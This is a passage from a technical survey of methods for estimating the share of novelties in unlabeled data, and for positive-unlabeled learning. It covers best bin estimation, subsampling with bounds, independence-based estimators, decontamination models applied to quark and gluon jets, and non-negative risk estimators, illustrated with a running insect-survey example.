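The estimate of 0.15 is low because 16 of the 50 novelties fall in that bin, where they count as nominal, as in the lower bound from a detector. Best bin estimation therefore underestimates π unless some bin is pure, meaning that it contains nominal cases and no novelties. If a pure bin exists, the error shrinks like 1/√min(m, n), multiplied by a constant that grows as the bin gets smaller. (The theorem requires both samples to exceed 2 log(4/δ)/G0, but its proof uses G0². For a bin with 1% of nominal cases and δ = 0.1, this raises the requirement from about 740 cases to 74,000.)

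Because of the constants in the proof, a guarantee against overestimating π takes far more data than one against underestimating it. With a pure bin that holds 60% of nominal cases, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, about 33,000 cases in each sample guarantee that the estimate is no more than 0.1 below π, but guaranteeing that it is no more than 0.1 above π takes about three billion. The proof allows the algorithm to select a bin with only 0.5% as many clean cases as the best one, and estimates from such a small bin are noisy. Garg and colleagues did not see this happen in their experiments, even with γ = 0.

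Requiring a pure bin is a weaker assumption than requiring the ideal classifier that AlphaMax relies on. Garg and colleagues give an example in which nominal cases fill a triangle above the horizontal axis and novelties fill one below it. A linear classifier trained on clean and unlabeled cases learns a tilted boundary and ranks some cases in the wrong order, but the bin it scores as most nominal still contains only nominal cases.

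### Alternating with training

A flexible neural network eventually memorizes which training cases came from the unlabeled sample. It then gives high scores to nominal cases in that sample, and estimates based on its scores get worse as training continues. To counter this, Garg and colleagues alternate between estimation and training in a procedure they call (TED)^n. After a warm-up on clean and unlabeled cases, each pass through the data has three steps:

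1. Apply best bin estimation to held-back cases.
2. Set aside that share of the unlabeled training cases, choosing the ones that look most nominal.
3. Train the network to separate the clean cases from the rest.

A better estimate removes more of the right cases from the training set, and the cleaner training set then gives a purer bin. The warm-up matters because early estimates of the nominal share are often close to 1, and using them would remove nearly every unlabeled case. The convergence guarantee covers best bin estimation with a fixed classifier, but not the alternation.

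### Comparisons from 2016 and 2021

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared five estimators on six standard datasets, reducing the two with the most features to 50 dimensions. The table gives the average absolute error when the two samples total 3,200 cases. "ROC" is Scott's practical version.

| Dataset | KM1 | KM2 | AlphaMax | ROC | Elkan–Noto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waveform | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.079 | 0.045 | 0.102 |
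| mushroom | 0.039 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| pageblocks | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.166 | 0.084 | 0.047 |
| shuttle | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| spambase | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.129 |
| digits | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.085 |

A kernel method was best on every dataset except mushroom. Results for smaller samples help separate noise from bias. If error shrinks like 1/√n, increasing the sample from 400 to 3,200 cases should reduce it by a factor of 2.8. KM2's error on waveform fell from 0.032 to 0.012, close to that factor. The Elkan–Noto error fell only from 0.127 to 0.102, as expected from a method that stays biased when the classes overlap.

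The kernel methods were no longer the most accurate on images. In 2021, Garg and colleagues tested seven estimators on image and text data with a true share of 0.5, again measuring absolute error. They reduced the data to 50 dimensions for KM2 and TIcE.

| Task and network | Alternation | Best bin | DEDPUL | AlphaMax | Elkan–Noto | KM2 | TIcE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, two groups of classes (ResNet) | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.125 | 0.192 | 0.168 | 0.251 |
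| CIFAR, dogs and cats (ResNet) | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.226 | 0.331 | 0.286 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 and 5–9 (simple network) | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| Film reviews (BERT) | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.120 | – | – |

On CIFAR, a set of small color photographs, KM2 was off by 0.17 and 0.33, against 0.03 on MNIST, a set of much simpler handwritten digits. Best bin estimation and DEDPUL were about equally accurate, so the main advantage of best bin estimation is its guarantee. In a separate run, best bin estimation was more accurate than Scott's version on all four image tasks. On the two groups of CIFAR classes, for instance, its error was 0.072, against 0.091 for Scott's version.

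Alternation made the largest difference, but its benefit depends on the network. With a simple fully connected network on the CIFAR groups, its error was 0.225, worse than plain best bin estimation (0.177) and DEDPUL (0.138). The figures for best bin estimation, DEDPUL, AlphaMax and Elkan–Noto are also optimistic, because Garg and colleagues chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on labeled data from both classes, which a real user would not have. A share of 0.5 is also a favorable case, because an error of 0.03 is small relative to 0.5 but would be larger than a true novelty share of 0.02.

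### Several known species

All these estimators assume that the known species occur in the same proportions, relative to one another, in both samples. These proportions will rarely match between a curated insect collection and a field catch. Sanderson and Scott instead estimate the share of each known species separately. For each species i with distribution P_i, they compute κ(PX|P_i), and they estimate the novelty share as 1 minus the sum of these values. This estimate converges to π if no mixture of the other species, known or unknown, contains P_i as a component. That condition holds if each known species has some individuals that could not belong to any other species.

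The disadvantage is that errors add up. Estimates of κ tend to be too high, and with 50 known species, an average excess of 0.002 each would make the estimated novelty share 0.1 too low.

### Additive density ratios

Sang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model*, replace irreducibility with an assumption about how features combine. They assume that the logarithm of p0/p1 is a constant plus a sum of functions of the single features,

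log(p0/p1) = c + u₁(x₁) + … + u_d(x_d),

where the functions can have any smooth shape. They prove that this determines π if both densities are positive throughout the region and at least two of the functions are not constant.

A small example shows why. Suppose insects have two features, wing shape and color, with two values each, and the four combinations are equally common among nominal insects. The learner knows pX/p0 and can calculate p1/p0 for any candidate π:

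| Shape, color | pX/p0 | p1/p0 if π = 0.4 | p1/p0 if π = 0.222 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.778 | 0.444 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.956 | 0.889 | 0.8 |
| 2, 1 | 0.956 | 0.889 | 0.8 |
| 2, 2 | 1.311 | 1.778 | 2.4 |

If the logarithm is additive, the product of the first and last ratios must equal the product of the middle two. Only π = 0.4 makes the two products equal, at 0.79. For π = 0.222, they are 0 and 0.64. With a single feature there is no such condition, so π is not identifiable.

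Estimators of κ would return 0.222 here, because that is the minimal novelty share. The two approaches rely on incompatible assumptions, because the conditions of Sang and colleagues' convergence theorem keep p1/p0 above a positive lower bound, which makes P1 reducible. A user therefore has to decide whether irreducibility or this lower bound is more plausible.

The fitting algorithm represents each function with splines, which are smoothly joined polynomial pieces. It alternates between computing each unlabeled case's probability of belonging to the known class and using these probabilities to update the model, setting the share to their average and refitting the functions by additive logistic regression. The likelihood can have several local peaks, so Sang and colleagues run the algorithm from 20 random starting points and keep the best result. They prove that the error in the estimated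 share, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution, and they calculate confidence intervals by resampling the data.

Simulations with five features and a known-class share of 0.4 compared the method with the older model in which every u_j is linear. With nonlinear functions and 6,250 labeled and 1,250 unlabeled cases, the additive model's estimates were on average 0.009 too low, which makes the novelty share slightly too high. The linear model's estimates were on average 0.049 too low in one nonlinear setting and 0.089 too high in the other. The 95% intervals need a reasonably large sample. In the nonlinear settings, they contained the true share only 73% and 61% of the time with 250 unlabeled cases, but at least 93% of the time with 500 or more. The log-ratio was additive in all three settings, so these simulations do not show what happens when features interact.

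Sang and colleagues also analyzed a European survey in which 1,145 of 24,231 respondents admitted to undeclared work. Here the known class is people who do such work, and the other respondents are the unlabeled sample. They estimate with their model that 8.2% of the others also did undeclared work (95% interval 4.0% to 12.4%), which raises the overall rate from under 5% to 12.5%. The true rate is unknown, and the estimate assumes that people who admit to undeclared work resemble those who hide it, an assumption Sang and colleagues call questionable.

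### Recent use

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses best bin estimation to estimate the share of the labeled class. Its summary of the method gives the plain minimum of GX/G0 and omits the allowance for sampling error. Implementing that formula literally would give the noisy estimate, which was 0.75 instead of 0.24 in the example with 200 insects.

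Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, recommend computing a lower bound on the share of each known class before estimating it. They base this on Blanchard and colleagues' bound, which applies to the unknown component instead. A lower bound on a known class's share amounts to an upper bound on the share of everything else, and no informative upper bound of that kind holds for all distributions. Their formula is valid only if the detector accepts at most a fraction α of cases from other classes, which the learner cannot check for the class without labels.

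The table lists the condition under which each main estimator converges to π, with n as the size of the smaller sample.

| Method | Assumption | Proven rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues (2010) | Irreducibility | None |
| Scott (2015), search over simple regions | Anchor set | 1/√n |
| Scott (2015), ROC version | Irreducibility and an ideal classifier | None |
| KM1 and KM2 | Separability with zero tolerance and a suitable threshold | 1/√n |
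| AlphaMax | Irreducibility and an ideal classifier | None |
| TIcE | Anchor set that a decision tree can isolate | None |
| DEDPUL | Irreducibility and an ideal classifier | None |
| Best bin estimation | Classifier with a pure bin | 1/√n |
| Additive density ratio | Additive log-ratio with at least two informative features | 1/√n, with a normal limit |

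## What can be done when the irreducibility assumption fails?

When the novelty distribution P1 contains a portion of P0, the usual estimators overestimate the nominal share and so underestimate the novelty share π, however much data the learner has. Correcting this bias requires information beyond the two samples.

A user who has a rough idea of the size of the hidden portion, κ(P1|P0), can estimate π by dividing the minimal novelty share, π*, by 1 − κ(P1|P0). In the running example, π* is 0.25. If an ecologist is confident that the hidden portion is at most 20%, then π lies between 0.25 and 0.31, apart from sampling error.

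### Three cases from practice

Zhu and colleagues describe three applications in which irreducibility fails. In each, the user wants to measure the known component, so the usual estimators overestimate its proportion.

In gamma-ray spectroscopy, some background radiation occurs at every energy the cesium source emits, so the estimators count part of the background as cesium. This error matters for detecting nuclear material. In marketing, no customer profile guarantees a purchase, so a company that relied on these estimators would overestimate its sales.

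The third case is underreporting in public health, for example of smoking or partner violence. The known component is people who report the condition, and the unknown component is everyone else, including people who have the condition but do not report it. Suppose that 20% of a population smokes and that 70% of smokers report it, regardless of their other characteristics. Reporters then make up 14% of the population. Even someone who is certain to be a smoker has only a 70% chance of reporting it, so if the features identify some smokers with certainty, the estimators converge to 0.14/0.7 = 20%.

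This estimate is wrong for the share of reporters, but it equals the share of smokers, which a health agency may care about more. The match requires all smokers to be equally likely to report. If some groups are more likely to report than others, the estimate generally matches neither share.

### Regrouping

*Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), an early version of *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, proposes replacing the problem with a similar one in which irreducibility holds. The method chooses a region A where novelties are rarest relative to nominal cases and counts the novelties in A as nominal. The remaining novelties never occur in A, so A is an anchor set and the existing estimators work. These estimators then estimate π(1 − P1(A)), which is still below π but can be closer to it than π* is.

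In the running example with π = 0.3125, 12% of novelties fall in cell a. Counting them as nominal gives a novelty share of 0.3125 × 0.88 = 0.275. The error falls from 0.0625 to 0.0375, so 60% of it remains, the same as the fraction of nominal insects in cell a. In general, the remaining fraction of the error equals the fraction of nominal cases in A when A is the region with the lowest ratio of P1 to P0. A smaller region with that ratio therefore removes more of the error but leaves fewer cases to estimate from.

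A learner cannot carry out this procedure because it would have to know how many of the cases in A are novel. According to Zhu and colleagues, Yao and colleagues' code instead takes the 10% of unlabeled cases that look most nominal and adds copies of all of them to the clean sample. Zhu and colleagues analyze an idealized version of this step and prove that it always lowers the estimated nominal share. This can help when the estimate was too high, but it introduces an error when irreducibility holds and the original estimate was correct.

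If the two samples are the same size and all the copied insects come from cell a, the enlarged clean sample has (0.6 + 0.1)/1.1 = 63.6% of its insects in cell a. The estimated nominal share is then 0.45/0.636 = 0.707, so the estimated novelty share is 0.293. This is better than 0.25 if π is 0.3125, but if π is 0.25, the method replaces a correct estimate with one that is 0.043 too high. No method that uses only the two samples can be right in both cases.

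### Using an upper bound on the probability of being nominal

Zhu and colleagues bring in outside knowledge explicitly. By Bayes' rule, an unlabeled case with features x is nominal with probability

η(x) = (1−π) · p0(x)/pX(x),

and therefore

1−π = η(x) · pX(x)/p0(x).

The learner can estimate the ratio on the right, so knowing η for a single kind of case is enough to find π. If a taxonomist establishes that 91.7% of the unlabeled insects in cell a belong to known species, then 1−π = 0.917 × 0.75 = 0.6875, and π = 0.3125.

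With many continuous features, no two cases are alike, and estimating the ratio at one chosen point is difficult. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask for a function u(x) that is never below η(x) and never above 1. The bound must also be tight somewhere, meaning that u equals η for some cases that occur under P0 (or comes arbitrarily close to it). The learner keeps each unlabeled case with probability u(x) and discards the rest. If c is the fraction kept, the kept cases have density u(x)pX(x)/c, and so

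c · (density of kept cases)/p0(x) = u(x) · pX(x)/p0(x) = (1−π) · u(x)/η(x).

The factor u/η is at least 1 everywhere and equals 1 where the bound is tight. The smallest value of the whole expression is therefore 1−π, which gives the identity

1−π = c · κ(kept cases | P0).

Irreducibility is the special case in which u = 1 everywhere. The bound u = 1 is always valid, and it is tight exactly when some cases are nominal with probability arbitrarily close to one.

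The identity leads directly to an algorithm, which Zhu and colleagues call subsampling:

1. Keep each unlabeled case with probability u(x).
2. Record the fraction kept, c.
3. Apply any existing estimator of the maximal nominal share to the clean sample and the kept cases.
4. Multiply the result by c.

Suppose there are 1,000 unlabeled insects, with u = 0.917 in cell a and u = 1 elsewhere. About 37 of the 450 insects in cell a are discarded, which matches the expected number of novelties there. This leaves about 963 of the 1,000 insects, so c is about 0.963. Of the kept insects, 42.9% are in cell a, compared with 60% of clean insects, and the estimator in step 3 returns 0.714. Multiplying by c gives 0.6875, as before.

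If u is a valid upper bound but tight nowhere, the method removes only part of the error. With u = 0.95 in cell a, the estimate of π is 0.29, which lies between π* and the true value. If u is too low, the estimate errs in the opposite direction. With u = 0.8, it is 0.40. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee that subsampling never increases the bias therefore depends on u being an upper bound.

They tested the method with four base estimators. For the gamma-ray case they simulated 50,000 counts per sample, with a background of 80% cobalt-60 and 20% terrestrial radiation and a cesium share between 10% and 75%. The average absolute errors in the cesium share were:

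| Base estimator | Original | With regrouping | With subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEDPUL | 0.045 | 0.117 | 0.013 |
| Elkan–Noto | 0.034 | 0.118 | 0.027 |
| Kernel method | 0.163 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| TIcE | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.019 |

All four original estimators overestimated the amount of cesium on average. Regrouping made two of them underestimate it by more than they had overestimated it before.

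Over all ten test settings, subsampling had the lowest error of the three versions in 37 of 40 comparisons. It had an advantage, because only the subsampled versions received extra information. In the tests on standard datasets, for example, they received either labeled cases from a related population or a set of known patients with a record of who reported. The results show that the method uses such information well when a user has it.

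### What the bound costs

Each application needs different information. Physicists can use established techniques to find a lower bound on the background counts at some energies, then subtract it from the total counts to get an upper bound on the cesium counts. A company can ask people whether they would buy its product. More people say yes than buy, so the fraction who say yes is an upper bound on the fraction who buy. This bound is tight only if some group of customers always does what it says. For underreported conditions, the user needs to find a group of patients who certainly have the condition and know what fraction of them report it.

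In the insect survey, a taxonomist who can recognize the lookalikes could examine a random sample of unlabeled insects from cell a. With 50 insects, this step alone would give the estimate of π a standard error of about 0.03.

Hirose and colleagues object that the highest probability of being nominal is usually unavailable. They look for identifying information in the relationships between features, as Sang and colleagues do with the additive density ratio model.

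### Features that are independent among novelties

The remainder Q_s = (PX − (1−s)P0)/s equals P1 when s = π. Hirose and colleagues assume that two features are independent within a class. If the clean sample is pure, they need this assumption only for the novelties, and the features of nominal cases can depend on each other in any way. The learner looks for the value of s at which the two features have zero covariance under Q_s.

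In the earlier example with two wing shapes and two colors, the minimal novelty share was 0.222, but the additive model gave π = 0.4. Under Q_s, the covariance between having the second shape and having the second color is −0.04 at s = 0.222 and +0.007 at s = 1. It is zero at s = 0.4, so the independence assumption also gives π = 0.4. The two methods agree because shape and color are independent in both classes here, which makes the log-ratio additive.

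To see when the method works, let w = π/s, let C0 be the covariance among nominal cases, and let Δ1 and Δ2 be the differences between novelties and nominal cases in the average of each feature. The covariance under Q_s is

(1−w)(C0 + wΔ1Δ2).

This is zero at the correct solution, w = 1, but also at w = −C0/(Δ1Δ2). The second solution can look plausible when C0 and Δ1Δ2 have opposite signs. Hirose and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with other functions of the features and keeping the solution that works each time. If the features are uncorrelated among nominal cases and one of them has the same average in both classes, the covariance is zero for every s, and the method gives no information.

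Features that differ only slightly between classes give a very noisy estimate. Hirose and colleagues prove that the error is approximately normal in large samples and give a formula for its variance. In the wing example, where each feature's average differs by only 1/6 between the classes, the formula implies a standard error of about 0.35 in π with 1,000 cases in each sample. That is too large for the estimate to be useful. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take more than 100,000 cases in each sample. Features that differ more between the classes would need far less data.

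Their tests used 2,000 cases per sample. They moved 20% of the known class into the other class to break irreducibility, and resampled the features so that independence held by construction. Under these conditions, their method had the lowest error on all four datasets. On a dataset of wines, for example, its error was 0.031, compared with 0.077 for DEDPUL and 0.129 for the kernel method KM2.

They also looked for naturally independent pairs of features in measurements of tumor cells and dried beans. They found 174 pairs in the tumor data over the two choices of class, but only six in the bean data. With a true share of 0.5, the average error was between 0.018 and 0.050. However, they found these pairs using labels from the unknown class, which a real user would not have.

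Unlike irreducibility, independence has consequences that a user can check. The learner uses one of them, zero covariance, to choose s. Independence also requires every function of one feature to be uncorrelated with every function of the other. Hirose and colleagues insert the estimated share and test this requirement with kernels. In simulations with two mixed samples, the test wrongly rejected independence about 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When the features had a correlation of 0.2 in the class under test, it rejected independence 57% of the time with 500 cases per sample and 99% with 2,000. A failure is a clear warning, but a pass does not prove that the estimate is correct, because a wrong value of s could also give independent features.

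Exact independence is often unrealistic, since large insects, for example, have both long wings and long legs. Hirose and colleagues also cover the case where two features are independent only after accounting for a third, such as body size. The learner predicts each feature from the third and looks for the share at which the prediction errors are uncorrelated. In simulations with a clean sample and a nominal share of 0.2, the average error was 0.044 with 100 cases per sample and 0.015 with 1,000. The test for this conditional independence misses violations more often than the simpler test for exact independence.

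### Several unlabeled batches and no clean sample

Kanamori and colleagues apply the same idea when there is no clean sample. The data are several batches that mix the same components in different unknown proportions, such as catches from several rivers. Because the proportions differ, each component equals some weighted combination of the batches, possibly with negative weights. They assume that every component has at least one pair of independent features, and they search for the combinations in which such a pair is independent.

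For two components that are both independent on the same pair of features, it is enough that each feature has a different distribution in the two components. If some components are dependent on that pair, the method also needs a "no-cancellation" condition, which requires that no combination involving them looks independent. In a symmetric example that violates this condition, the search returned false solutions that checks on held-out data could not eliminate.

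The estimator measures dependence as a kernel distance between the joint distribution of two features and the product of their separate distributions. It uses one part of the data to search for combinations with a small distance and another part to select among them. The distance on the second part also shows whether a chosen combination is compatible with independence.

Kanamori and colleagues tested the independence method on three populations of cells from lymphoma samples, which they mixed into three batches. They measured the relative error in the estimated proportions. When each batch was 80% one population and 10% each of the other two, the error was 0.108, slightly worse than the 0.098 from a method based on classifying cells by batch. When the batches were more similar (67%, 17% and 17%), the independence method had the lower error, 0.168 against 0.191.

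With only two populations, the older methods were better. Across four degrees of mixing, best bin estimation had errors between 0.014 and 0.031, while the independence method had errors between 0.039 and 0.207. The independence method is therefore most useful when there are several components or a specific reason to doubt irreducibility.

### When the clean sample contains novelties

Sometimes a user has a mostly nominal sample but no pure one. Blanchard and colleagues studied this problem in 2016, extending a 2013 paper by Scott, Blanchard and Handy. Their motivating example was a detector that must distinguish neutrons from gamma rays. A strong gamma-ray source gives a sample with few neutrons, because the only neutrons come from the background. But fission produces both kinds of particle, so about half of a "neutron" sample may be gamma rays.

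Let π′ be the novelty share in the supposedly clean sample, whose distribution is PC = (1−π′)P0 + π′P1, and suppose π′ < π. The ratio of the two observed densities, pX/pC, still rises with L = p1/p0. Blanchard and colleagues assume that P0 and P1 are *mutually irreducible*, meaning that neither contains a portion of the other, so L comes arbitrarily close to zero for some cases and grows without limit for others. Where L is close to zero, nearly all cases in both samples are nominal, and pX/pC is close to its lowest value, (1−π)/(1−π′). Where L is very large, nearly all cases are novel, and the ratio is close to its highest value, π/π′. These two values give the learner two equations for the two unknowns, π and π′.

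The learner can estimate both values with the methods for clean samples by applying them once in each direction. Write k = κ(PX|PC) for the lowest ratio and j = κ(PC|PX) for one over the highest. Then

π = (1−k)/(1−jk) and π′ = jπ.

If π = 0.25 and π′ = 0.05, for example, k is 0.789 and j is 0.2, and the formulas return the original shares.

Knowing both shares also makes it possible to correct the false positive rate. For a detector that flags a fraction FC of the contaminated sample and FX of the unlabeled one, the true rate is

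(πFC − π′FX)/(π − π′).

With 5% contamination, the detector that flags cell b has an FC of 32.5% and an FX of 42.5%, and the formula gives the correct rate of 30%.

But mutual irreducibility is a strong extra condition. It requires some cases to be almost certainly novel, as well as some to be almost certainly nominal. In the running example, no case is almost certainly novel. The ratio L is highest in cell b, at only 2.67, so 37.5% of P0 could consist of P1. If the learner wrongly assumes mutual irreducibility, the formulas give π = 0.53 and π′ = 0.41 instead of 0.25 and 0.05. Ignoring the contamination would give π = 0.21, which is much closer. When no cases are clearly novel, correcting for slight contamination can therefore produce a worse estimate than ignoring it.

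Blanchard and colleagues describe the mutually irreducible solution as *maximal denoising*. Of all the explanations that fit the two samples, it has the largest total contamination, π′ + (1−π), and the largest distance between P0 and P1. This is why the formulas in the running example attribute as much of the overlap as possible to contamination.

*Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott, 2017) extends the theory to any number of components and samples. It shows that infinitely many decompositions fit the data if at least two of the samples differ and one of them contains every component. To select one decomposition, the paper assumes *joint irreducibility*, meaning that no mixture of some of the components contains a mixture of the others. It also requires enough variation in the mixing proportions.

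One application is topic modeling, in which each document is a mixture of topics and each topic is a distribution over words. Here joint irreducibility means that every topic has an "anchor word" that no other topic uses. With continuous features, joint irreducibility is a weaker condition, and all the components may occur in the same region. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call their algorithm for this problem Demix.

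### Quark and gluon jets

Physicists have used this approach to separate jets started by quarks from jets started by gluons. No experiment produces a pure sample of either, but different types of collision produce them in different proportions. Metodiev and Thaler pointed out in *On the Topic of Jets* (2018) that this is a topic-modeling problem. Each collision sample is a document, each bin of a histogram is a word, and the two topics are quark jets and gluon jets. The method subtracts as much of each sample as possible from the other, and the two remainders are the estimated topics.

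The method requires that the two samples contain quark and gluon jets in different proportions, and that each type of jet look the same in both samples. It also requires mutual irreducibility, which depends on what is measured. *An operational definition of quark and gluon jets* (2018) shows that, in a standard first approximation, mutual irreducibility fails for two common types of single measurement, although it may hold for several measurements together.

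In this approximation, the cumulative distribution of a measurement such as jet mass for gluon jets equals the one for quark jets raised to the power 9/4. The ratio of the gluon density to the quark density then ranges from 0 to 9/4. The gluon distribution therefore contains no portion of the quark distribution, but 4/9 of the quark distribution could be made up of the gluon distribution. The subtraction would recover the gluon distribution correctly but remove far too much from the quark distribution.

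Counting the particles in a jet works much better. If the counts followed Poisson distributions with means of 8 for quark jets and 18 for gluon jets, the hidden portion would be e^(−10), or about one in 20,000, of the gluon distribution. *QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* (2024) reports that no known measurement satisfies mutual irreducibility exactly, but that the particle count comes close enough to work well on simulated data.

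Physicists have responded to the remaining violations in three ways. Some use the assumption to define the categories. *Disentangling Quarks and Gluons with CMS Open Data* (2022) stresses that mutual irreducibility is an assumption, but one that defines "quark jet" and "gluon jet" in terms of measurable quantities. *Data-driven extraction of the substructure of quark and gluon jets* (2022) likewise uses Demix and mutual irreducibility to compare jets from proton collisions with those from heavy-nucleus collisions. Defining the categories this way is reasonable for jets because the quark and gluon labels apply statistically to samples, not to individual jets. It would be less satisfactory for insects, because each insect belongs to a species whether or not the camera can distinguish that species from others.

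Others calculate the hidden portions from theory or simulation and correct for them, as Metodiev and Thaler did for quark jets with a standard simulation program. The correction is only as accurate as the simulation, which the method was partly meant to replace.

A third option is to design a better measurement. *Pure Quark and Gluon Observables in Collinear Drop* (2022) notes that most jet measurements violate mutual irreducibility. It proposes some quantities that vanish if a sample contains only quark jets and others that vanish if it contains only gluon jets.

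## What does the theory of positive and unlabeled learning add?

PU learning starts from the same two samples as semi-supervised novelty detection, but it usually aims to minimize the overall error rate rather than maximize the detection rate within a false positive limit. Weighing the two kinds of error requires the nominal share, 1−π, which the PU literature calls the class prior, written here as θ.

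### Counting errors without labeled novelties

A detector with false positive rate R0 that misses a fraction R1 of novelties misclassifies a fraction θR0 + πR1 of all cases. In the running example, where π = 0.25, flagging cell b alone misclassifies 27.5% of the insects, and flagging both b and c misclassifies 30%. Flagging nothing misclassifies only 25%, so the classifier with the fewest errors finds no new species.

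The learner cannot measure R1, but it can measure RX, the fraction of unlabeled cases that the detector leaves unflagged. Since RX = πR1 + θ(1−R0), the error is

θR0 + πR1 = RX + 2θR0 − θ.

For the detector that flags cell b, this gives 0.575 + 0.45 − 0.75 = 0.275, as before. The two samples supply both rates on the right, so only θ is unknown. A learner that holds R0 at a fixed limit and minimizes RX does not need θ, because the other two terms are then constant.

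Training a neural network requires a smooth loss in place of a count of errors. Let g(x) be a score that is high for cases that look nominal. Let ℓ₀(g) be the loss if the case is in fact nominal and ℓ₁(g) the loss if it is novel. The quantity to minimize, called the risk, is θE₀[ℓ₀(g)] + πE₁[ℓ₁(g)], where E₀ and E₁ are averages over nominal cases and novelties. Substituting πp1 = pX − θp0 removes the average over novelties:

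risk = θE₀[ℓ₀(g)] + E_X[ℓ₁(g)] − θE₀[ℓ₁(g)].

The middle term treats every unlabeled case as a novelty, so it includes extra loss from the nominal cases among them. The last term uses the clean sample to subtract this extra loss. Replacing the three averages with sample averages gives an unbiased estimate of the risk for any fixed classifier.

Marthinus du Plessis and colleagues developed this estimator in 2014 and 2015. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (Le, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2023) formulates it with the normal class as the labeled one, as here, and extends the approach to data that also include some labeled anomalies.

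The choice of loss affects how hard training is. If ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ always add to 1, the risk simplifies to 2θE₀[ℓ₀(g)] + E_X[ℓ₁(g)] − θ, so ordinary software for weighted classification can minimize it. But such a loss is never convex, and training may stop at a local minimum. If ℓ₀ − ℓ₁ = −g, as with the logistic loss, the problem can be convex, and for linear models a solver can find the global minimum.

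PU learning can even beat ordinary supervised learning. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compared upper bounds on the error of each. With m clean cases, n unlabeled cases and k labeled novelties, PU learning has a lower bound than supervised learning on the labeled cases if

θ/√m + 1/√n < π/√k.

With π = 0.25 and unlimited unlabeled data, this holds as long as there is less than one labeled novelty for every nine clean cases. With π = 0.01, there must be less than one for every 9,800 clean cases. This compares bounds, not actual errors, but it suggests that a few labeled novelties help a lot when novelties are rare.

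### Overfitting and the non-negative correction

The unbiased estimate works well for simple models and badly for flexible ones. A flexible network can memorize the clean training cases and flag everything else, including every unlabeled training case. With θ = 0.75, its estimated error is then 0 + 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, but it flags every new insect and is wrong 75% of the time. With an unbounded loss such as the logistic loss, the estimate can fall without limit as the network becomes more confident.

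Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) showed this on handwritten digits in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. They trained a small network to separate even from odd digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. The training risk kept falling and became negative. On test data, the network at first did better than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd labeled digits, but by the end it did worse.

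Their remedy uses the fact that the last two terms of the risk together equal πE₁[ℓ₁(g)], which cannot be negative. They replace any negative estimate of it with zero:

corrected risk = θÊ₀[ℓ₀(g)] + max{0, Ê_X[ℓ₁(g)] − θÊ₀[ℓ₁(g)]},

where the hats mark sample averages. In the digit experiment, the network trained this way had the lowest test risk of the three at the end. With a linear model, the correction never came into play.

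The formula alone does not rule out memorization. The network that memorized the clean sample has a corrected error of exactly zero, the lowest possible value. The correction only removes the incentive to push the estimate below zero. The training algorithm also counteracts overfitting as it processes the data in small batches. When the difference inside the maximum falls below a tolerance for some batch, the algorithm takes a step that raises the difference again, which partly undoes the overfitting on that batch.

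The corrected estimate is never lower than the unbiased one, so on average it is too high. Kiryo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed classifier, this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. Their printed bound on the probability that the correction applies is missing the factor π that multiplies the average loss on novelties. Le and colleagues include the corresponding factor in their version.

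The factor matters when novelties are rare. Suppose each sample has 10,000 cases, and the loss lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.2 over novelties. The bound on the chance that the correction applies is about 10⁻¹⁴ for π = 0.25 but 0.96 for π = 0.01, and a bound so close to 1 guarantees almost nothing.

Recent methods still build on these two estimators. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) derives a new non-negative estimator for classes of very unequal size. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead penalizes the classifier when its average loss on a sample differs from a perfect classifier's. For the insects, a perfect classifier would flag none of the clean sample and 25% of the unlabeled one, so the network that flags every unlabeled case would be penalized. But a network could still avoid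 the penalty by memorizing and flagging a random quarter of the unlabeled cases. The derivation also assumes that a perfect classifier exists.

### Labels from a separate sample or from the same one

The risk formula assumes that the unlabeled sample comes from PX, independently of the clean sample. Elkan and Noto's 2008 paper *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* instead uses the single-training-set scenario, which starts with one sample from PX. Each nominal case in it has the same probability c of being labeled, and all the cases without labels form the unlabeled sample.

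The clean sample has distribution P0 under both schemes, but the unlabeled one changes, because labeling removes nominal cases from it. Suppose that an ecologist catches 1,000 insects, of which 750 are nominal, and labels 300 of these (c = 0.4). The other 700 insects include 450 nominal ones, so the nominal share among them is 64%, not 75%. In general it is

(1−c)θ / (1−cθ).

In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often create test data this way and then apply methods designed for two independent samples. This biases the risk estimate, because the learner subtracts more nominal cases than the unlabeled sample contains.

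In the running example, cell b's density ratio of 1.42 is just below the error-minimizing threshold of 2θ = 1.5, so the best rule flags nothing. Among the 700 leftover insects, the ratio rises to 1.60. The learner therefore flags cell b and misclassifies 27.5% of future insects instead of 25%.

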